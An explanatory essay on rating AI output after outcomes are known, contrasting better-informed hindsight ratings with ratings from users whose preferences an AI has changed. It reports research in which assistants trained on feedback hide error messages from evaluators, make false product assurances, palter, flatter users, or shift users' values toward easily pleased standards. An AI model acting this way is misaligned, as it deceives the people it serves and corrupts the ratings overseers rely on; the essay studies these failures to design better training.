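# Rating AI after the fact: a judge who has seen the outcome and a judge the AI has changed

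## What are the two reasons to rate an AI's behaviour after the fact?

Companies train AI systems partly on ratings. An evaluator, either a person or a model standing in for one, rates how good the system's output was, usually as soon as the conversation ends. Rating after the fact means waiting until the evaluator has seen some of the consequences, or a plausible simulation of them. For example, the evaluator might learn whether a recommended laptop did the job or whether career advice led to a career.

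One reason to rate an AI's behaviour after the fact is that a later evaluator knows more. Advice that sounded good but turned out badly gets a low rating, so a system trained on late ratings has less to gain from misleading people. The other reason is that a later evaluator may care about different things, and people often treat their later view of a choice as the wiser one. But the AI may have helped change what the person cares about, and training on the changed person's approval can then reward the AI for that change.

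### From a rating to a trained model

The usual method for turning human judgements into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule for what to do in each situation.

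Most of the human data consists of comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that links such choices to the reward model's scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, given prompt x. The reward model's score is r, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.5 for y₁ gives about 82%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so waiting for hindsight affects training only because outcomes lower the scores of some answers more than others.

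A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats each human judgement as a noisy, partial observation of an underlying utility function, a single scale of how desirable the model's behaviour is. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they learn from the same judgements and inherit any flaws in them.

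The quality of the proxy depends on what the labeller can see. The common formats in Lambert's chapter on preference data are a choice between two answers, a score from 1 to 5, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chat reply. In each, the labeller judges the text on the screen. That can be enough for arithmetic, which a program can often check, but it is not enough for advice, because most of what makes advice good or bad has not happened yet.

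The labeller therefore has to predict the outcome. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human feedback in general is best understood as a relative judgement based on anticipated outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the AI being rated can influence that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's merits raises the customer's expectations, which raises the rating. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

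OpenAI ran into the timing problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed. But OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

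That remedy delays the rating, so both reasons for waiting apply at once. After three months, a user has a better idea of whether ChatGPT's advice worked, and has also spent three months talking to ChatGPT, which may have changed how they judge it.

### What the evaluator knows and what the evaluator wants

A rating depends on the evaluator's knowledge (what they believe happened or will happen) and on their standard (what they care about when rating). Either can change without the other. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give an example of each in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences. A woman prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop preferring it, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. A man who tires of his usual mustard and starts to like another brand need not have learned anything.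 Philosophers call the toothpaste case doxastic (belief-based) preference change and the mustard case valuational.

Not everyone accepts that the mustard case is real. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing look like changes of taste but can all be explained by changes in circumstances, such as prices, income and information, while tastes stay fixed. If this held everywhere, a late rating would just be a better-informed one, and nobody would need to worry about who had influenced the evaluator. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt it, citing shifts in behaviour that track hormones, blood sugar and age, and the ordinary experience of outgrowing childhood tastes. They also note that self-restraint is hard to make sense of if people never have a real change of preference to plan for.

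In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) propose a way that a person's preferences can change without new facts. They describe each option as a point in a space of many dimensions, which for a job might include pay, status, free time and interest. Only some dimensions motivate the person at a given moment, and preferences can change when a different set becomes salient. A persuasive adviser might change someone's preferences in this way.

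There is also a rough test for why a late rating rose. If it rose because the evaluator learned something, then telling the same facts to someone who shares the evaluator's original aims but never met the AI should raise that person's rating too. If it doesn't, a change in the evaluator's standard is the more likely explanation.

Most formal work on AI training has either handled one half of the distinction or merged the two. Liang and colleagues treat the user's preferences as a fixed parameter, so only beliefs about the world can change in their model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the evaluator change, and the score for the same event can change as a result. But its model changes a whole "cognitive state" that combines preferences, beliefs and emotions. Comparing the two effects requires varying the evaluator's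 knowledge and standard separately.

### Three advisers

In an invented example, a client with a steady job wants to earn more and asks an AI adviser about a year-long course that would use up most of their savings. Three different advisers recommend the course, and the client rates the advice from 1 to 5.

The candid adviser states the price, says that graduates typically get a modest pay rise, and suggests studying in the evenings so the client can keep their job. The client finds this advice sensible but a little flat, and rates it 3. A year later, the client has received the modest rise and increases the rating to 3.5.

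The deceptive adviser describes a promotion as almost certain. The client is delighted and gives a rating of 4.5. When no promotion comes and the savings are gone, the rating falls to 2.

The altering adviser also overstates the prospects, though by less, and gets a 4. In the same consultation it encourages the client to see study as a calling and wanting money as rather shallow. The client comes to this view gradually during the months of the course, so the 4 still reflects the client's original interest in pay. The client's pay does not rise, so by the original standard the advice deserves a 2. But by the end of the year the client cares about study for its own sake, has done a lot of it, and rates the advice 4.5.

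| Adviser | Immediate rating, original standard | Outcome known, original standard | Outcome known, standard the client ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Deceptive | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Altering | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |

A different adviser scores highest in each column: the deceptive one on immediate ratings, the candid one on ratings by the original standard with the outcome known, and the altering one on ratings by the standard the client ends up with. If the reward model's scores matched these ratings, the formula above would give the altering adviser an 18% chance of beating the candid adviser under the original standard and a 73% chance under the final one.

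The deceptive adviser does badly in both outcome-informed columns, because an evaluator who has seen the outcome can tell that the promise was false, whether or not their standard has changed. A change of standard gives an adviser another way to earn a high mark after a bad result.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her, and Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. One of the training goals Carroll and colleagues examine is a final-reward objective, which scores everything that happened by the standard the person holds at the end.

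*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends judging from the end. Its condition for good AI behaviour is that the person, judging by their final preferences, should not reject the course of events by more than a tolerated amount. Its reason is that people regret some things they enjoyed at the time and come to affirm others that felt hard, which is often true. But the altering adviser, with a mark of 4.5, also meets this condition, and *Constructive Alignment* concedes that its choices here involve normative commitments that need further study.

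### Splitting the change in a rating

The altering adviser's rating rises from 4 early on to 4.5 later, and this rise is the sum of two much larger changes. Under the original standard, learning the outcome lowers the rating from 4 to 2, an information effect of −2. With the outcome known, the change of standard then raises it from 2 to 4.5, an alteration effect of +2.5. An honest adviser whose course turned out slightly better than promised could also be rated 4 and then 4.5, with an information effect of +0.5 and no alteration. A developer who has only the two ratings cannot distinguish these cases, and might conclude that the altering adviser's advice also turned out better than promised.

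The split depends on the order of the steps. To show this, we need a fourth number, the rating the client would give with the altered standard but without knowing the outcome. Suppose it is 4.8, since a client who already loves study and still expects a pay rise has little to complain about.

| Altering adviser | Outcome not seen | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 4 | 2 |
| Altered standard | 4.8 | 4.5 |

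If the standard changes first, the rating rises from 4 to 4.8, an alteration effect of only +0.8. The news then lowers it to 4.5, an information effect of −0.3. The total is still +0.5, but both effects are smaller in this order because the bad news is about money, and it hurts far less once the person has stopped caring about money.

Economists know this problem well. In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) shows that the results of the two orders differ by exactly the joint effect of the two changes, which here is 4.5 − 2 − 4.8 + 4 = 1.7. She gives the example of a cup of instant coffee. A step-by-step split has to credit the pleasure of drinking it to either the powder or the water, depending on which went in last. She prefers to report the joint effect separately. This choice can reverse a finding. In Romanian census data for 1977 to 1992, the effect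 of changing tastes on how often people paired up with partners of equal education was negative when Naszodi kept the joint effect separate, and positive when she counted it as part of the effect of tastes.

Another remedy is to average over every possible order, a method called the Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) examines it as a way for banks to explain why one loss forecast differs from the last. In the example, the Shapley value gives an information effect of −1.15 and an alteration effect of +1.65.

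Averaging the two orders suits a bank that has no reason to prefer one. A developer who trains on ratings has a reason to take the information first, because that order includes the rating the developer wants, made with the outcome known and the original standard still in place. The −2 then measures how much too high the immediate rating was, and the +2.5 measures how much too high the changed client's rating is. The averaged figures measure neither. Anyone who quotes an alteration effect should say which order produced it, since the effect for the same client can be 2.5 or 0.8 depending on the order.

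A judge who knows the outcome but applies their original standard can take the facts into account without being swayed by the AI's influence on them. We can presume the original standard is the better one because the AI under evaluation had no part in forming it. This is only a presumption, since people do sometimes outgrow a poor standard.

Unfortunately, nobody can collect that rating from a changed client. Mei and Lin warn that their method works only if the analyst can run every mixed case, with old inputs in some places and new ones in others. A bank can often do this because it still has last year's economic scenario on file, but there is no such record of the client's old standard. The client held that standard only before the course, when the outcome was still unknown. The developer can ask the client to imagine having kept the old aims, but the answer is a changed person's guess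 about an earlier self. The 4 and the 4.5 come directly from the client, while the 2 and the 4.8 are estimates at best, and the 2 is the only one of the four ratings that puts the altering adviser below the candid one.

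## Why does seeing the outcome weaken the incentive to deceive, and by how much?

A training process that collects the deceptive adviser's immediate rating of 4.5, but not the rating of 2 that follows when no promotion comes, will produce more advice of this kind, even if nobody intends it.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this claim in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their evaluator judges an AI from incomplete evidence. In one example, an assistant is meant to install two programs on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can discard error messages, so a failed installation may leave nothing in the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

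Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator assigns a probability to each possible explanation of a log and rates the log by the probability-weighted average of their values. They write J(π) for the true expected value of a policy π, and J_obs(π) for the value it appears to have from its logs. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs, which need not be the one with the highest J.

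Some invented figures show how the two differ. Suppose the second installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and skipping the program is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the program, so it rates the log −1.

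| Policy | Apparent value, J_obs | True value, J |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Skip the program | −1 | 0 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. It stops favouring hiding only when the evaluator is at least 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure. In their version of the example, Lang and colleagues calculated the point at which agents should switch between hiding errors and showing them, and their trained agents switched at exactly that point.

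They call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy has it relative to a reference policy if it looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it more. Here the reference policy shows its errors, and the evaluator never overestimates it. When errors are hidden, the evaluator mistakes a −5 for a −1 half the time, so the average overestimate is 2. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything. It rests on an account of deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

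The second failure occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves a silent log, and the evaluator tends to take silence as a sign of laziness. The assistant can then get a better rating by switching on a detailed log that proves it did the work, even though the user would rather not have it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the evaluator underestimates the assistant less but the user is worse off. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

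Their theorem is that a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures. The argument is short. For any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate)

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the left side the evaluation error. When the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each best on only one measure, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its evaluation error is larger. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more than the other policy, underestimate it less, or both. Greater overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

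Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the evaluator's blind spots without changing what the evaluator sees. In four small test cases, they gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the ratings how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

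In practice, nobody has an exact description of an evaluator's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises the approach by modelling which features of events an evaluator thinks in terms of and what they believe about each. But even a perfect model of the evaluator can't supply facts that never affected a rating, so the evaluator has to see more for the ratings to reflect those facts.

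### Foresight and hindsight

Unlike the evaluator of a software log, who is missing facts about the past, someone rating advice is mostly missing facts about the future, and the adviser has just been talking to them about that future. Liang and colleagues centre their theory on this. They point out that Lang's model ends when the interaction ends, but the worst harm from bad advice comes later, when the person acts on it.

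They define two ways of valuing a conversation once it is over. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, θ the customer's preferences, and EU(s, z; θ) the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would. Then:

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the customer's own beliefs, b(s | z)

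Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a separate world model, P_W(s)

The customer's state of mind affects the foresight value by determining both what they do next and what they expect to come of it. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value just by making the customer more hopeful. The customer's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through what they do. The assistant still gets credit or blame for persuading someone to buy a television, but raising their expectations of how well it will work doesn't in itself raise the hindsight value.

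Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the only one in the shop isn't 8K. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and leaving with nothing 0. If the assistant is honest, the customer leaves with nothing. If it lies convincingly, the customer becomes 90% sure that the set is 8K and buys it. The foresight value of the lie is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so immediate ratings reward lying. Its hindsight value is −1, so ratings made with the outcome known reward honesty.

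The world model doesn't have to be very good for this to work. If it is right about the television only 80% of the time, the lie has an average value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. In this example, lying has a positive average value only if the world model is wrong more than half the time. But the assistant's words must not affect the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that even a language model with the same flaws as the assistant can serve as the world model.

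The world model's mistakes can still do harm, even though it is independent of the assistant. If the model consistently overrates a brand, an assistant that steers customers towards that brand will score well, whatever it says to get them there. The assistant can't create such an error by talking, but training can teach it to exploit one that already exists. So hindsight simulation removes the reward for making people too hopeful about their choices, but still rewards steering them towards choices the simulator overrates.

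### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

Even a perfect simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues work out how much the evaluator can miss by stopping after N steps. They assume that each later step counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. When the evaluator compares two policies, the consequences they haven't seen can shift the true difference by at most

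γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The formula adds up the differences in reward after step N in the worst case, where one policy gets the best possible reward at every later step and the other gets the worst. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 10, and the bound is as follows.

| Steps seen, N | Most that unseen steps can change the comparison | Share of the largest possible difference |
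|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 90% |
| 5 | 5.31 | 53% |
| 10 | 3.14 | 31% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. Each step cuts the bound by a tenth, so halving it takes between six and seven steps. If the client in the course example counted each step as a month, a year of hindsight would still leave about 25% unseen.

The bound also limits how far a rating can go wrong. Suppose two courses of events are equally good in the long run, so that a fully informed evaluator would choose each half the time. Under the usual formula for noisy choices, with the noise parameter set to 1, an evaluator who sees 20 steps might choose one of them between 25% and 75% of the time. With 50 steps, the range narrows to 49% to 51%.

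The result depends heavily on γ. For a more patient person, with γ = 0.99, seeing 50 steps still leaves 60% of the largest possible difference out of view. Many choices are easier than the worst case because most of what matters happens early. A buyer usually finds out within days whether a television has the right resolution, while someone who changes career may wait years to know if it was a good idea. The bound covers only what the evaluator hasn't seen yet, so it doesn't limit the damage from a simulation that gets the early steps wrong.

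### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, tested the idea in three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course adviser, each with ten product categories. In every scenario, a customer with one firm requirement chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features, and some were listed as "not specified", so it didn't know those either.

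The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two rival stores, decided what to buy and then picked the service it preferred. In the immediate-feedback condition, it compared the stores right after the conversations. In the partial-hindsight condition, it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement. An oracle condition revealed everything. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing.

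The researchers scored each result by how well it served the customer's real interests. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. A suitable purchase has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets 0.77. The researchers converted satisfaction ratings from the usual five-point scale to a range from −1 to 1.

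The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for the final step of RLHF.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced an assistant that got almost perfect ratings but harmed its customers. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so a mean utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction fell by more than half and utility rose by 0.89, to 0.18. That is still modest, but an average of 1 was impossible because some scenarios offered no suitable product.

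The last row tests the claim that the simulator can be weak. The assistant's own model predicted outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size, but utility still rose by 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the larger model. This fits the theory, in which independence matters more than accuracy. The researchers included the simulated outcomes in the comparisons they collected for training, so the assistant could not influence those outcomes as it learned.

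Immediate feedback produced lower utility under stronger optimisation. Utility was −0.51 with DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, and −0.71 with PPO. Partial hindsight gave 0.18 with both. PPO keeps generating new answers and searching for those that score well, so it has more opportunity to exploit a flaw in the ratings. In the restaurant and course settings, which the researchers tested with Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while lowering utility, and hindsight improved utility.

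*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used models from the same shop to test whether assistants trained on immediate feedback lost track of the facts or stopped reporting them. Within each scenario, the researchers varied only what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs lost much less accuracy than its statements did, so most of the change was in what the model reported.

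The same researchers found that, after training, paltering harmed customers the most, more than outright falsehood did. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, the estimated reduction in the customer's utility from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards. An evaluator checking a conversation for lies might miss paltering. An evaluator who has seen the outcome doesn't have to spot it, because the bad purchase lowers the rating either way.

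Hindsight training in the shop also had some effect on other tasks. On the hallucination questions in TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50. Both trained versions had received their extra training only on shopping.

All of this training used a simulated customer. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a television with the wrong resolution is an easy failure to recognise. Agreement would probably be lower for advice about a career or a relationship.

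### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online, using ten of the shopping scenarios. Half the participants talked to a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

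| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants, with the worse one slightly ahead. Once people had seen the outcome, they rated the hindsight-trained assistant 1.06 points higher, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Its regret rate, based on decisions to return the product, was also much lower. People's immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with how well they had done only when the assistant had trained on hindsight.

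The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is an information effect of −1.09, in the terms of the earlier example. For the hindsight-trained assistant, the information effect was +0.02. These averages include people who bought nothing and therefore learned nothing, so the fall was probably larger than 1.09 among people who used the worse assistant and bought something.

The fall can reasonably be read as a pure information effect because the evaluator's standard could hardly change during the experiment. The researchers told participants what they needed, and the conversation was too short and narrow to give them much reason to need something else. The assistants' answers were written in advance, and participants could ask only about the feature and the price.

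The same design means that the study couldn't have detected an alteration effect. If an assistant had persuaded customers that caring about resolution is shallow, the study would have missed the change. If it had persuaded them to want no television at all, they would have left without buying and never seen an outcome. The theory has the same gap, because θ stays fixed throughout. Using the hindsight value keeps the assistant from influencing the forecast of what will happen, but the assistant can still influence the preferences that decide whether the result was good.

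The study gives good evidence that training on outcomes removes most of the reward for misleading people when they know what they want and the outcome quickly shows whether they got it. The evidence comes from one research group and from models that were small even when the work appeared. A more capable assistant might be better at finding what a judge with hindsight still misses.

### What real outcomes leave out

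Simulated outcomes are available immediately and can be as detailed as the designer likes. Real outcomes are harder to learn from, partly because they depend on luck. A candid adviser might say that nine in ten graduates of a course get a pay rise, and the client might be the one who doesn't. The client will probably rate the advice lower even though it was sound.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. People rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the best-known of these experiments with 692 participants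 instead of the original 20. In it, a man with a heart condition has a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed. Their ratings of the decision to operate differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made it.

Asking evaluators to ignore luck may not help much. Aiyer and colleagues still found a gap of 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

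This is less damaging to outcome-informed ratings than it looks. In these experiments, people learned nothing about the decision from the outcome, because they already knew everything the decision maker knew. Someone who took an AI's advice usually knows less than the AI did, and a bad outcome may be the first sign that the AI left something out. Luck also tends to even out over thousands of ratings. If two advisers' clients are equally lucky, the better adviser will get higher ratings on average.

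Rare disasters are a bigger problem. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the heart operation question. On a scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision averaged 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died, a gap of 0.78. If evaluators lowered their ratings by that much after a death and knew nothing else about the risk, doubling the chance of death from 8% to 16% would lower an adviser's average rating by only 0.06. Each adviser whose patient died would take a large penalty, but it would take a great many ratings to tell a dangerous adviser from a safe one.

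Waiting for outcomes also makes training harder. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for users' well-being, observes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. A company can collect a comparison between two answers in seconds, but by the time it knows how a year of career advice turned out, it may have replaced the model that gave it.

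Watching what people do can shorten the wait. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that a returned item or a cancelled booking can reveal a problem that the user couldn't see during the conversation. It also warns that behaviour is a biased signal. Returns and cancellations still take time, too. Advertisers have long dealt with similar delays, and *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, describes methods that predict long-term results from early signals, using records of how such signals developed in the past. These methods bring prediction back into the rating, but they base it on other people's results rather than the hopes of the person being advised. The AI could still influence the early signal, for instance by talking a disappointed customer out of returning a product.

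Even a prompt outcome shows only what followed the choice the person made. Liang and colleagues report such a failure in their simulated shop. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Machines at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 machine met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. Partial hindsight revealed nothing about the cheaper machine, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain. Lang's problem remains, because the evaluator sees the result of the purchase but not of the alternatives, and training can reward an assistant for keeping quiet about them.

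A shop can fix this by listing every product, but nobody can list the lives a client might have led. Researchers can compare groups instead. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this, run by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants from a representative UK sample. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers questioned everyone again two to three weeks later.

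About 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, against 59.5% in the control group, who had talked about hobbies and also received suggestions. But the advice on personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being over the conversation about hobbies. People who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, and the difference had gone by the follow-up. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell whether both kinds of chat helped a little or neither did. The figures for following advice are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

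In the follow-up, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, which is very close to an outcome-informed rating. People who reported following the advice answered about one point higher than people who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues found almost the same gap in both groups, 1.00 for personal advice and 0.98 for hobbies, so the gap alone is not good evidence that the advice worked. People who follow suggestions may simply be more motivated to change things, or more inclined to report that things have improved. Even after living with the consequences for weeks, participants could not know how they would have felt after a different conversation.

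Ratings of an adviser can also differ when the advice makes no difference to what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between the three conditions. The researchers needed the group without advice to see whether advice changed donations at all.

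OpenAI's plan to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily has the same problem. If a company had trained on the follow-up answers in the UK trial, it would have rewarded a chatbot that discussed hobbies about as much as one that gave advice on health, careers and relationships.

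## When does training on a changed person's rating reward the change?

Training on ratings given months later sometimes rewards an AI for changing what its users care about. This happens when the changed person rates the outcome higher than they would have rated, if left unchanged, the best outcome the AI could have achieved without changing them.

### A model in which the standard can move

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. A single reward function leaves no room for a person whose standard changes. Carroll and colleagues make room in what they call a dynamic-reward model. The person has a cognitive state θ, and the AI's actions can affect it:

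T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′, given the current state s, the person's current θ, and the AI's action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be worth 10 to someone in January and −100 to them in June. For now we can read θ as the person's standard, though it includes more than that.

With several reward functions in play, the developer has to choose which one scores what. The final-reward objective uses the last one for everything. For a course of events lasting H steps, it is

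Final reward = sum over all steps t of R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θH is the standard the person holds at the end. Steps that the person lived through with one standard get their score from another. A real-time objective instead scores each step by the standard the person holds at that step, and an initial-reward objective keeps the first standard throughout.

To say that an AI changed someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes the person's standard develop differently from that baseline. If even one of the best policies doesn't, there is no influence incentive in this sense, although training may still produce one that does. The definition also counts side effects. An objective that rewarded only random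 behaviour would probably change people too, even though changing them wouldn't raise the score. To find out whether an objective rewards influence, we have to check whether influencing the person raises the score.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook. The values below combine this example with a second one that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

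| Bob's standard | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

If the AI shows Bob the material, he ends the step as a conspiracy theorist and scores it 100. If the AI does nothing, he ends the step unchanged and scores it 10. The final-reward objective therefore favours converting him, even when there is only one step. Original Bob's −100 doesn't enter the calculation, so the AI would still do best by converting him if that score were −1,000,000.

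Scoring each step by the standard Bob holds at the time protects him a little more, because the first step then lowers the AI's score.

| Steps | Final reward, convert Bob | Final reward, leave him alone | Real-time reward, convert Bob | Real-time reward, leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob becomes worthwhile at the third step. Under the final-reward objective it is worthwhile at once.

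For a single step, influence pays when

R_new(the influence) > R_old(the best the AI can do without it)

If original Bob gave 100 to being left alone, the two options would tie and there would be no incentive to influence him. If he gave it 101, leaving him alone would win. So the objective rewards moving people towards standards that are easier to satisfy or that come with more enthusiastic ratings, not change as such. The comparison requires the two Bobs' numbers to be on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues note is contested. Rating forms also treat everyone's numbers as if they were on the same scale, since five stars from someone the AI has changed count the same as five stars from anyone else.

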